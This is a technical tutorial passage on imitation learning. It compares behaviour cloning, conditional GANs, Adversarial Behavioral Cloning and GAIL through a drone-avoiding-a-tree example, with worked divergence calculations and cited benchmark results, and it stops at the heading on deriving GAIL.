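# Conditional GANs and adversarial imitation as ways of copying expert behaviour

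## Behaviour cloning and generative adversarial networks

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a simulated car or a game character, learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) count both people and other programs as experts. Engineers use imitation learning when demonstrating the task is easier than defining a numerical reward for it, or when learning by trial and error would be dangerous.

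The oldest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to give the expert's recorded actions a high probability. Adversarial methods train the agent alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the expert's data from the agent's. The agent learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. These methods are based on the generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique introduced in 2014 for generating data such as images.

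### A drone, a tree and some vocabulary

Suppose a human pilot has flown a drone towards the same tree in a wood many times, passing it on the left about half the time and on the right the other half. Either side is fine, but flying straight on would hit the tree.

The *state*, $s$, is the situation at one moment, here the drone's position and speed and the tree's position. A real drone has only its camera's view of the state, which textbooks call an observation. The methods still apply, though they may work less well. The *action*, $a$, is what the drone does next, here a single steering number, where −1 means swerve left, 0 means hold course and +1 means swerve right. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory in which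 the expert controls the drone. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) covers these definitions at length.

### Cloning as maximum likelihood

Behaviour cloning chops the demonstrations into $M$ separate state-action pairs and treats them as an ordinary supervised learning problem. How probable would the pilot's actions be if the policy, with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, were doing the choosing? Training pushes that probability as high as it will go:

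$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This is maximum likelihood. The sum treats the pairs as independent, although successive moments of one flight are not. Santana points out that the formula therefore leaves out any link between one action and the next.

If the drone had only three buttons, for left, straight and right, the policy would output a probability for each. With enough data, maximum likelihood would set these to 50%, 0% and 50%, matching the expert's behaviour.

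Steering is continuous, though, and a network can't list a probability for every real number. The usual shortcut is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The network outputs a mean $\mu(s)$, and the policy spreads its probability around that mean with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log \sigma - \text{constant}$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, only the first term depends on the mean, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the squared error, which is smallest at the average of the recorded actions. The average of −1 and +1 is 0, which steers into the tree.

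The drone can still hit the tree if $\sigma$ is fitted as well. The best $\sigma$ is 1, and the peak stays at 0. If any command between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the trunk, a random draw from this curve hits it about 38% of the time. If the pilot goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, the mean moves to −0.4, which still hits the trunk. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) explain in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* that the learned mean remains the average even when the variance is fitted, so it can fall between two *modes*, the distinct ways in which the expert acts in one situation. This is called mode averaging. Machado and Antonelo (2026) add in *Diffusion-2BC* that a finite network may settle on one mode instead. The drone would then always go left, which avoids the tree but never reproduces the pilot's flights to the right.

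The three-button drone shows that the problem here comes from the bell curve, not from maximum likelihood. A mixture density network, from Christopher Bishop's 1994 report *Mixture Density Networks*, outputs the weights, centres and widths of several bell curves, so one can be centred on left and another on right. A diffusion policy starts from a random action and uses a network to remove the noise in small steps, so some random starts end at left and others at right. Both still count as likelihood-based imitation (diffusion training works with a bound on the likelihood). Sorting each control into bins also gets the single-control drone past the tree. With two controls, however, Pearce and colleagues warn that separate bins lose the coordination between the controls, so a policy might combine the bank of a left-hand pass with the climb of a right-hand one.

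In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) trained a drone policy in simulation to imitate an expert program that had a complete 3D map, then flew it through real forests at 3 to 10 metres per second. Their network proposes three short paths at a time, each with an estimated collision cost, and the drone picks from the safest. A version with only one path did worse, which they attribute to the average of the expert's paths often running into an obstacle. On a simpler task, a claw machine in which any toy in view is a correct target, Machado and Antonelo's diffusion-based policy had an 85% lower average error than a squared-error policy.

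*Diffusion Policy* (2023) reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 robot-arm manipulation tasks, and listed the ability to handle several modes among its advantages. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, with plain squared-error regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Most of the performance gap disappeared, and what remained was on tasks that need high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

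Pan and colleagues also sampled many actions from the flow policies at states chosen for their ambiguity, and saw either a single cluster or no clear clusters. When they replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples, success fell from 80% to 76% on the hardest of three tasks and by two points on the other two. If averaging does so little harm, the trained policies were not choosing between distinct options, such as the two sides of a tree. A Gaussian policy still fails where the expert's choices lie on either side of a bad action, but a claim that another method does better *because* it captures several modes needs evidence that the trained policy has them.

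### Compounding error

Mode averaging can ruin a single decision. Cloning also has a weakness that shows up only over a whole flight, where one slip can lead to more. Say the cloned policy slips on 1% of steps, independently each time. The chance of 100 clean steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and the average flight of that length contains one slip. That would be tolerable if a slip affected only one step, but the drone then drifts to a spot where the pilot never flew. The training data hold no example of how to get back, so the next action is little better than a guess and may carry the drone further out.

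In the worst case, the drone never recovers, and every step after the first slip is bad. A slip rate of 0.1% then produces on average about 5 bad steps in a flight of 100 steps and about 19 in a flight of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows more generally that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can incur up to $T^2\epsilon$ in extra cost over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. On some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

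Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the cloned policy, records the states the policy reaches, asks the expert for the right action in each, adds the answers to the data, retrains, and repeats. The extra cost is then roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the states the *learner* visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow with $T^2$. This is consistent with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which shows that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert while it learns.

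In forest flight, the errors of behaviour cloning seem to be repairable with further expert corrections. The drone in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) learned from a human pilot how to react in places where the pilot would not have ended up, and it avoided more than 680 trees over 3.4 km. *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods directly in simulated forests of two densities. Cloning alone succeeded 80% of the time in the sparser forests and 70% in the denser ones, while cloning followed by DAgger reached 100% and 90%. With the limited amount of simulated camera data allowed, DAgger without the cloning stage reached only 30% and 10%. The comparison used ten forests per density, so these percentages are rough estimates.

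### Three measures of distance

Maximum likelihood can also be described in terms of a divergence between distributions, which makes it easier to compare with a GAN. If $p$ is the expert's distribution of actions in some state and $q$ is the learner's, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are. It is not symmetric, so it has two versions, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, $m = (p+q)/2$.

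$$\text{Forward KL:}\quad KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

$$\text{Reverse KL:}\quad KL(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

$$\text{JS:}\quad JS(p, q) = \tfrac12 KL(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 KL(q \,\|\, m)$$

(For continuous actions, integrals replace the sums.) All three are zero when the learner matches the expert exactly, and positive otherwise.

Forward KL averages over what the expert does, so it penalises omissions. It becomes infinite if the learner gives zero probability to something the expert sometimes does. Only one term depends on the learner, $-\sum_a p(a) \log q(a)$, which is the negative average log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Behaviour cloning maximises that log-likelihood, so it minimises forward KL, at least in the limit of plentiful data. This also explains why the bell curve failed, because it has to cover both −1 and +1, and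 a single bell curve can do that only by covering the tree as well.

Reverse KL averages over what the *learner* does. It penalises actions that the expert never takes, and it charges comparatively little for leaving one of the expert's habits out. JS penalises both kinds of error but never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. Here are the values for the three-button drone, with a pilot who goes left and right equally often:

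| Learner | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, half each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Left, straight or right, a third each | 0.41 | infinite | 0.13 |
| Always straight | infinite | infinite | 0.69 |

None of these measures accounts for whether the learner hits the tree. Under JS, the learner that crashes on one flight in three is closer to the pilot than the learner that always passes safely on the left.

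### The original GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted to train a model to produce realistic data without having to compute a likelihood. Their generator, $G$, turns random noise $z$ into a sample. Their discriminator, $D$, takes a sample $x$ and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. They compare the two to a gang of counterfeiters and the police, each side's progress forcing the other to improve. In symbols:

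$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a low probability of being real. Training the discriminator raises the sum of the two terms, while training the generator lowers it by reducing the second term, the only one the generator affects.

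Now hold the generator fixed and let $q$ be the distribution of its samples. At any one point $x$, the discriminator's output contributes $p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1-D(x))$, and so the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

If the generator always sends the drone left, $D^*$ is $0.5/(0.5+1)$, or one third, at left and 1 at right. Left turns get a low score because the generator makes too many of them, even though each one is a good left turn.

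Put $D^*$ back into the objective. The midpoint $m$ is half of $p+q$, so $p/(p+q)$ equals $\tfrac12\, p/m$, and likewise for $q$. Taking the two halves out of the logarithms leaves

$$-\log 4 + KL(p \,\|\, m) + KL(q \,\|\, m) = -\log 4 + 2\,JS(p,q)$$

The generator therefore minimises the JS divergence when the discriminator is optimal. The divergence reaches its minimum when $q = p$, where $D^*$ is one half everywhere and so does no better than chance.

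That result assumes a perfect discriminator and a generator that can represent any distribution. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one training step for each network. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's samples so confidently that $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is nearly flat and gives the generator little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient at the start. So the claim that GANs minimise JS is at best roughly true of the networks people train. Training still needs only samples from the generator, not a formula for their probability, so nobody has to assume that the distribution is a bell curve.

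### From driving networks to GAIL

Behaviour cloning goes back to the driving networks of the late 1980s, notably ALVINN, which steered a van from camera images. Its developers noticed that a human driver who stays on the road never shows the network how to return to it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis date inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert seems to be pursuing, to 2000. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng built on it in 2004 with apprenticeship learning, in which the agent learns its policy from the inferred reward. Abbeel, Ng and Adam Coates later used this approach to fly helicopter aerobatics. DAgger followed around 2010 and GANs in 2014. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon combined imitation learning with GANs in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, the discriminator supplies the reward, and the policy learns to match the expert's occupancy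 measure, which is how often the expert visits each state-action pair.

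## A conditional GAN trained to copy single actions

The smallest adversarial change to behaviour cloning keeps the data and replaces the loss. The learner still has nothing but recorded state-action pairs, and a discriminator's output takes the place of the likelihood. (GAIL also runs the policy in an environment during training, which the method here never does.)

The original GAN has nowhere to put the state. Trained on the pilot's steering commands, it would learn how often the pilot goes left over all the flights together, and it might then go left at a tree that the pilot always passes on the right. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, solved the same problem for images by feeding an extra input, the condition, to both networks. They generated handwritten digits to order, with the digit's label as the condition, and they generated tags for photographs,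 where several different tags can be right for one picture. With the state as the condition and the action as the output, their objective becomes

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{expert},\, z}[\log(1 - D(s, G(s,z)))]$$

The generator $G$ is now the policy. It turns a state $s$ and random noise $z$ into one action, and different draws of $z$ in the same state can give different actions. The discriminator receives the state and the action together, so a left turn passes as the pilot's only in states where the pilot might have turned left.

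### The training loop

Training alternates between the two networks, as in the original GAN:

1. Draw a batch of state-action pairs from the recordings.
2. Draw fresh noise for each state in the batch and compute the policy's own action there.
3. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the policy's pairs.
4. Compute new actions for a batch of recorded states, feed them to the discriminator, and adjust the policy so that the output rises. The discriminator stays fixed during this step.

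No step needs a drone or a simulator. The recorded actions enter only in step 3, so the policy learns about them entirely through the discriminator. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the gradient in step 4 is

$$\nabla_\theta \log D(s, G_\theta(s,z)) = \frac{\partial \log D(s,a)}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = G_\theta(s,z)} \cdot \nabla_\theta G_\theta(s,z)$$

The first factor is the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to the steering command. If the policy proposes −0.3 and the output rises as the command moves towards −1, the slope is negative and the update moves the command to the left. Squared-error cloning would instead move it towards the command the pilot gave at that recorded moment, which may have been a right turn.

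This works because steering is continuous. Gradients can't pass directly through a sampled button press, so a policy that chooses among three buttons needs another way to learn from the discriminator, such as using the discriminator's output as a reward.

### One state worked by hand

For example, in one state the pilot might go left 70% of the time and right 30%, while the generator currently goes left and right equally often. The optimal discriminator is still $p/(p+q)$, computed separately for each state. It gives $0.7/(0.7+0.5) = 0.583$ to left and $0.3/(0.3+0.5) = 0.375$ to right. Left scores higher because the generator goes left less often than the pilot.

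In the objective above, the generator pays $\log(1-D)$ for each action, which comes to −0.88 for left and −0.47 for right. Lower is better, so it gains by shifting some of its probability from right to left. The scores then change:

| Generator's share of left turns | Optimal $D$ at left | Optimal $D$ at right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.375 |
| 60% | 0.538 | 0.429 |
| 70% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
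| 100% | 0.412 | 1.000 |

Once the generator goes left 70% of the time, it can't improve its score any further. But if the discriminator stayed at its first pair of scores, the generator's best response would be to go left every time, and the next discriminator would then score right higher. The two networks therefore have to change in small steps, and training can still oscillate.

The generator changes its share of left turns by changing which noise values lead to which side. Suppose the noise $z$ is a single draw from a standard normal distribution. To go left 70% of the time, the network would have to output −1 for $z$ below about 0.52 and +1 above it. But the usual kind of neural network is continuous, so its output can't jump from −1 to +1. Near 0.52, it passes through every command in between, including those that hit the tree. If commands from −0.5 to 0.5 again hit the trunk, about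 10% of draws crash with a slope of 3.5 at the crossing, and getting down to 1% takes a slope of about 35.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove a general version of this. For any map from Gaussian noise to actions, the number of modes that can each receive more than a given probability is at most one plus a multiple of $L/\Delta$, where $L$ is the map's steepest slope and $\Delta$ is the gap between modes. Their experiments used flow policies, but the proof also covers a conditional GAN with Gaussian noise. On two navigation tasks with two and four routes, the trained maps were steep between modes, and the policies succeeded 100% and 99% of the time. On two tasks with 16 routes, the maps were gentler and success fell to 47% and 41%, even though the policies represented all or nearly all of the routes. The number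 of routes changed along with the steepness, so these runs can't separate the two effects, but they show that a policy can reproduce every mode and still fail often by landing between them.

### Why the generator can ignore its noise

The worked example assumed that the discriminator has access to the pilot's 70/30 split in that exact state, but real recordings never contain this split. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that when states are continuous, each recorded state comes with exactly one action, because the expert never returns to the same state.

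Taken literally, the training objective therefore scores a policy that ignores its noise above one that copies the pilot's true behaviour. A generator that memorises the recordings and returns the one recorded action in each state, whatever the noise, matches the data perfectly, so no discriminator can beat chance against it. A generator that behaves as the pilot would, going left 70% of the time in each of those states, produces many state-action pairs that are not in the recordings, and a discriminator powerful enough to memorise the data would reject them.

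Real networks, however, are smooth. If the pilot went left at one point and right from a centimetre further on, a discriminator of modest size can't fully separate the two points, so it will accept both turns at both. A generator that always goes left will then score worse than one that varies its turns. Whether the policy uses its noise therefore depends on how densely the recordings cover the states and how finely the discriminator can tell them apart. When the state is a camera image, close neighbours are rare, so training should put only weak pressure on the policy to use its noise. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the objective rather than from measurements.

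Mirza and Osindero avoided this problem by repeating each picture in the training set once for every tag it carried, so their discriminator saw several correct tags for the same picture. Few demonstration datasets pair the same input with several correct actions.

The usual sampling scheme compares the expert's and the policy's actions in the same batch of states. Yang, Wang and colleagues instead draw a separate batch of states for the policy and treat all the state-action pairs as samples from one joint distribution. They prove that both schemes target the same JS divergence, and argue that theirs estimates it better from limited data. Their scheme did better on 11 of 16 benchmark datasets, with an average score of 58.8 against 55.4. However, those policies also learned from rewards, so the scores do not isolate the effect on imitation. A generator that memorises the recordings is still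 a perfect solution under the new sampling. They address this problem more directly by also adding small random shifts to the states given to the policy, which forces it to produce plausible actions between the recorded states.

### No probability to report

A conditional GAN can generate actions but cannot compute the probability density of a given action, as a Gaussian policy or a mixture density network can. Goodfellow and colleagues listed this among the disadvantages of the original GAN. To compare their model with others, they estimated a density by placing a small Gaussian on each generated sample, then measured how probable the test data were under that density. They warned that such estimates vary a lot and work poorly in high dimensions. By the same method, Mirza and Osindero's conditional GAN scored 132 on handwritten digits, compared with 225 for the original GAN (higher is better),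 and they presented their results as a proof of concept.

A conditional GAN generates actions without giving their probability density, which removes a convenient check on a policy. An engineer who clones the pilot by maximum likelihood can hold back some flights, compute how probable the model makes them, and stop training when that probability falls. With a conditional GAN, the engineer has to estimate probabilities by sampling. This is easy for one state and one control, where 1,000 draws will estimate the share of left turns to within a percentage point or two. For a robot hand with 20 joints, or for a whole flight, it would take far too many samples. The missing density also rules out later training methods that need the log-probability of each action, including many standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

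Even an optimal discriminator doesn't supply the missing information, because $D/(1-D)$ gives only $p/q$, the ratio of the expert's probability to the policy's. In the worked state that ratio is $0.583/0.417$, or 1.4, which matches 70% over 50%. Neither probability can be recovered from the ratio alone, and once training has succeeded the ratio is 1 everywhere.

### Training only on the expert's states

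Both terms of the objective use only states from the recordings, so the discriminator is never trained to compare actions in states the pilot never reached. Replacing the likelihood with a discriminator therefore does not fix compounding error.

Matching the expert closely in the recorded states gives some protection. Yang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the divergence between the states two policies visit is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ measures how much their actions differ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that sets how much later steps count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, $\epsilon$ is multiplied by 10,000. The bound grows with the square of the horizon, as Ross and colleagues found for cloning. Their remedy, DAgger, should in principle work here too, since it only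 adds expert actions in new states to the data.

### Adversarial Behavioral Cloning

Adversarial Behavioral Cloning, from Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues' *ABC* (2022), is the closest method to this description that researchers have tested on its own. Their motivating example is also a quadcopter facing a tree. They call the method a hybrid of a conditional GAN and DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy by following the gradient of a learned value estimate.

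ABC differs from the loop above in two ways. Its policy has no noise input, so it gives one fixed action per state. Its discriminator compares the expert's pairs with a growing store of other pairs, whereas a standard GAN uses only the policy's latest output. The store initially contains the expert's states paired with random actions drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the discriminator first learns to distinguish these pairs from the demonstrations. The algorithm then updates the policy by gradient ascent on the discriminator's output. At regular intervals, it adds the policy's current actions to the store and retrains the discriminator.

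Training the discriminator against random actions explains most of ABC's behaviour. The random actions are uniformly distributed, so the discriminator gives its highest output where the expert's actions are most concentrated. A policy trained to increase that output settles at a single local maximum, which is one of the expert's modes.

Hudson and colleagues show this on a one-step problem in which the demonstrated actions cluster around −1 and 1. The reward is about 0.98 at either value and almost zero in between. Behaviour cloning predicted −0.07, while ABC found one of the two peaks. ABC needed only the initial random actions, without ever adding the policy's own. The discriminator therefore served as a fixed map of where the expert's actions lie, and the success in this example did not depend on any back-and-forth between the two networks.

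The larger tests were in simulation. In the navigation task, a point starts near the bottom left of a square and can earn reward at the top left or the bottom right. A forbidden patch in the middle ends the episode, so a policy that heads between the goals fails. Each goal had 1,000 demonstrations. The other task was to make Hopper, a one-legged robot, move as fast as possible. Its demonstrations were 200 trajectories from a trained expert. For the harder version, Hudson and colleagues mixed in 100 trajectories of random actions.

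| Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, top-left goal only | 758 | 778 |
| Navigation, bottom-right goal only | 779 | 751 |
| Navigation, both goals | 0.22 | 758 |
| Hopper, expert only | 631 ± 4 | 622 ± 5 |
| Hopper, expert plus random | 10 ± 19 | 527 ± 52 |

(The figures are average rewards. Those for Hopper cover five training runs, with standard deviations.)

The two methods scored about the same when the data had a single clear answer in each state. With two goals, or with random actions mixed in, cloning collapsed and ABC mostly did not. Averaging explains the Hopper result. Near the start of an episode, about a third of the recorded actions are random and average out to zero, so the cloned command is roughly a third weaker than the expert's, although the peak of the distribution does not move.

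That test suits ABC unusually well, though, because the contamination consists of uniform random actions, which are exactly what the discriminator first learns to reject. A second demonstrator who made the same mistake every time would create a separate peak, and ABC might learn to copy the mistake.

The experiment is also a narrow test of adversarial against likelihood-based training, since it compares ABC's deterministic policy with a single Gaussian. The results show that choosing one mode beats averaging two when the average is bad. They can't show that a conditional GAN reproduces both of the expert's routes, because a policy with one action per state can never take both from the same starting point, and the reward is high even if it always heads for the same corner. They also don't show that a discriminator beats maximum likelihood with a more flexible model. The obvious baseline for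 that, a mixture density network with two Gaussians, is missing.

A policy trained without a discriminator can also succeed often while reproducing only one of the demonstrated behaviours. Datres and colleagues trained several policies on a surgical robot to grasp tissue, using demonstrations of two ways to do it. The regression policy averaged the two and never succeeded. One policy with a random latent input collapsed to a single way during training and succeeded 85% of the time.

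Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022) address the question ABC leaves open with a small experiment in *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the adversarial training and varied the generator. The data formed a circle, with the state on one axis and the action on the other, so nearly every state had more than one correct action. Deterministic and Gaussian generators both missed modes, while a generator free to use its noise captured all of them. Yang, Wang and colleagues saw much the same with data in eight clusters. So a conditional GAN can use its noise, at least where the state is a single number and the recordings leave few gaps. Both groups judged the fit from plots, and these experiments did not measure coverage on harder tasks.

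### A GAN loss against a cloning loss

ABC's tests were designed around cases where averaging fails, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning*, tried a GAN loss on tasks where squared-error cloning already works. Their method trains a policy with a cloning loss plus a loss from a diffusion model, which measures how well each state-action pair fits the demonstrations. To justify using a diffusion model, they replaced it with other generative models, including a GAN whose generator was the policy. As in ABC, the policy took only the state as input, with no noise.

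In the Maze task, a point has to reach a random goal in a two-dimensional maze, after training on 100 demonstrations. In FetchPick, a robot arm lifts an object to a target position. The success rates, over three training runs, were:

| Loss used to train the policy | Maze | FetchPick |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 92.1% ± 3.6 | 91.6% ± 5.8 |
| GAN only | 54.8% ± 4.4 | 41.8% ± 24.9 |
| Diffusion model only | 79.6% ± 9.6 | 14.2% ± 16.2 |
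| GAN plus cloning | 93.0% ± 3.5 | 90.3% ± 4.3 |
| Diffusion model plus cloning | 95.4% ± 1.7 | 97.5% ± 1.9 |

The GAN loss alone did far worse than plain cloning on both tasks, and adding it to the cloning loss made no clear difference. However, the paper reports the Maze results inconsistently. Its appendix text gives lower figures, 50.29% for the GAN loss alone and 71.64% for the combination, but cites the same table that the figures above come from. The GAN loss alone is far worse than cloning in both sets of figures. If the lower figures are right, adding it to the cloning loss also clearly reduces performance.

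We can't tell from this result how well adversarial training handles several modes. Maze has the most varied demonstrations of the six tasks by Chen and colleagues' measure, but that measure sorts all the states into just ten groups, so it can't distinguish one state with two options from many states with one option each. Squared-error cloning reached 92%, so averaging evidently did little damage. On a task like that, a discriminator has no mode averaging to correct, and adversarial training replaces the policy's direct target in each state with an indirect one that keeps changing.

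ABC matched cloning on its single-goal data, but Chen and colleagues' GAN scored 37 points below cloning in the maze. The data may explain the difference, since ABC had 1,000 demonstrations of a single goal, while the maze's 100 were spread over random starts and goals. ABC's discriminator also kept training against random and old actions, which may have given the policy a steadier gradient. Neither group tested these explanations.

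## Matching states as well as actions: generative adversarial imitation learning

A conditional GAN compares the policy with the expert only in recorded states, so its training gives no guidance for states the expert never visited. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, addressed this by running the policy during training. Their discriminator receives both the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes there, so the policy can lose reward just for reaching a state unlike the expert's.

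### A drone that slips off its track

Suppose the drone has to follow a marked track through the wood. The pilot never leaves the track, so the recordings contain only on-track states. The learner slips off with probability 0.1 per step, and we assume that training can't remove these slips. Once off the track, it steers back with probability $p$ per step.

Over a long flight, the drone returns to the track as often as it leaves. If $x$ is the share of time it spends off the track, then $0.1(1-x) = px$, which gives $x = 0.1/(0.1+p)$.

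Behaviour cloning has no data from off the track, so $p$ is whatever the network happens to produce there. If that value is 0.1, the drone spends half its time off the track. A conditional GAN leaves $p$ undetermined for the same reason.

We can now train a discriminator on the states that the pilot and the learner visit. Its optimal output $D$ for a state is the pilot's share of time there, divided by the sum of the pilot's and the learner's shares. This is $1/(1+0.5)$, or 0.67, on the track and 0 off it. With a reward of $-\log(1-D)$ at each step, the learner gets 1.10 on the track and nothing off it.

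Off the track, both steering back and carrying on score zero, because the pilot did neither there. The discriminator therefore doesn't identify the right action. Steering back is better only because it leads to a place where the next reward is higher, so the learner has to be trained on its total future reward, which is a reinforcement learning problem. That training pushes $p$ towards 1:

| Chance of steering back, $p$ | Time off the track | Optimal $D$ on the track | Reward on the track | JS divergence |
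|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, work through a similar case with only two demonstrations. Each run lasts two steps and starts in one of two good states with equal probability. The expert's action keeps the agent in the good states, while the other action leads to a bad state with no way out. Both demonstrations start in the same state, so the cloned policy picks an action at random when a run starts in the other one. It reaches the bad state in a quarter of runs and loses an average of 0.5 out of a possible 2 points. Matching state-action visits at the first step doesn't help, because both actions are equally far from the data. But a wrong action leads to the bad state at the second step, where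 the expert never goes, so the policy that most closely matches the expert's visits over both steps always avoids it.

This depends on wrong actions affecting later states. Xu and colleagues also describe tasks in which every state leads only back to itself, whatever the agent does. A bad action then doesn't change later states, and matching gives no guidance where demonstrations are missing.

Matching can do worse than cloning on such tasks. Suppose a one-step task starts in either of two states with equal probability, but only four of ten demonstrations start in the first. Xu and colleagues measure distance by summing the absolute differences in visits to each state-action pair. By that measure, a learner that errs a fifth of the time in the first state fits the demonstrations as well as the expert's own policy does, whereas cloning makes no errors on this task. The JS divergence puts the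 expert's policy closer to the demonstrations, at 0.005, than the learner's, at 0.037, so the choice of distance matters here too.

### The occupancy measure

The share of time spent in each state and action has a formal counterpart, the occupancy measure:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The occupancy measure adds up the chances of being in state $s$ at each step, with later steps weighted less by the discount factor $\gamma$, and multiplies the total by the chance of taking action $a$ there. The values sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ gives a probability distribution, which is the form used for the JS divergence below.

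A policy's expected total cost is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's occupancy times its cost. So two policies with the same occupancy measure perform equally well under every cost function, including the expert's own, which nobody has specified.

Matching the occupancy measure also amounts to matching the policy, because the policy can be read off from it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho_\pi(s,a')}$$

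If the drone spends 17% of its time off the track and steers back for half of that time, $p$ must be 0.5. The formula is undefined only in states the policy never visits, where it gives zero divided by zero.

With unlimited demonstrations and a learner that could copy them perfectly, cloning and occupancy matching would therefore both recover the expert's policy. When the copy is imperfect, cloning counts errors only in states the expert visits, whereas occupancy matching also counts the time the learner spends in other states because of its errors.

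### Abbeel and Ng's earlier game

The idea of matching the states an expert visits is older than GANs. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something. A policy's expected reward then depends only on its *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature. A learner whose totals are close to the expert's will earn nearly the same reward, whatever the true weights are.

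Their algorithm starts with a random policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, which is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a standard classifier. If that margin is tiny, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and starts another round. At the end, some random mixture of the policies it has found comes close to the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng do not guarantee that the final weights match the expert's true ones.

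They tested this in a highway driving simulator with two-minute demonstrations of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. After 30 rounds, they picked one policy per style by inspection and judged that each reproduced its style. The measurements matched less closely. When the goal was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator spent about 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy about 32%.

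Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes the algorithm as a zero-sum game between a classifier and an imitator in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. He also explains why the classifier trains against all the earlier policies. If it responded only to the latest one, the two sides could go round in circles indefinitely. (Adversarial Behavioral Cloning's growing store of old actions serves a similar purpose.)

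Christiano also points out a weakness. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner can't. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. The learner may then keep trying to collect stars at the expense of its score, even if it could have scored as well as the human. Imitating the expert is a good substitute for pursuing the expert's goal only when the learner can match the expert closely.

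### Deriving GAIL

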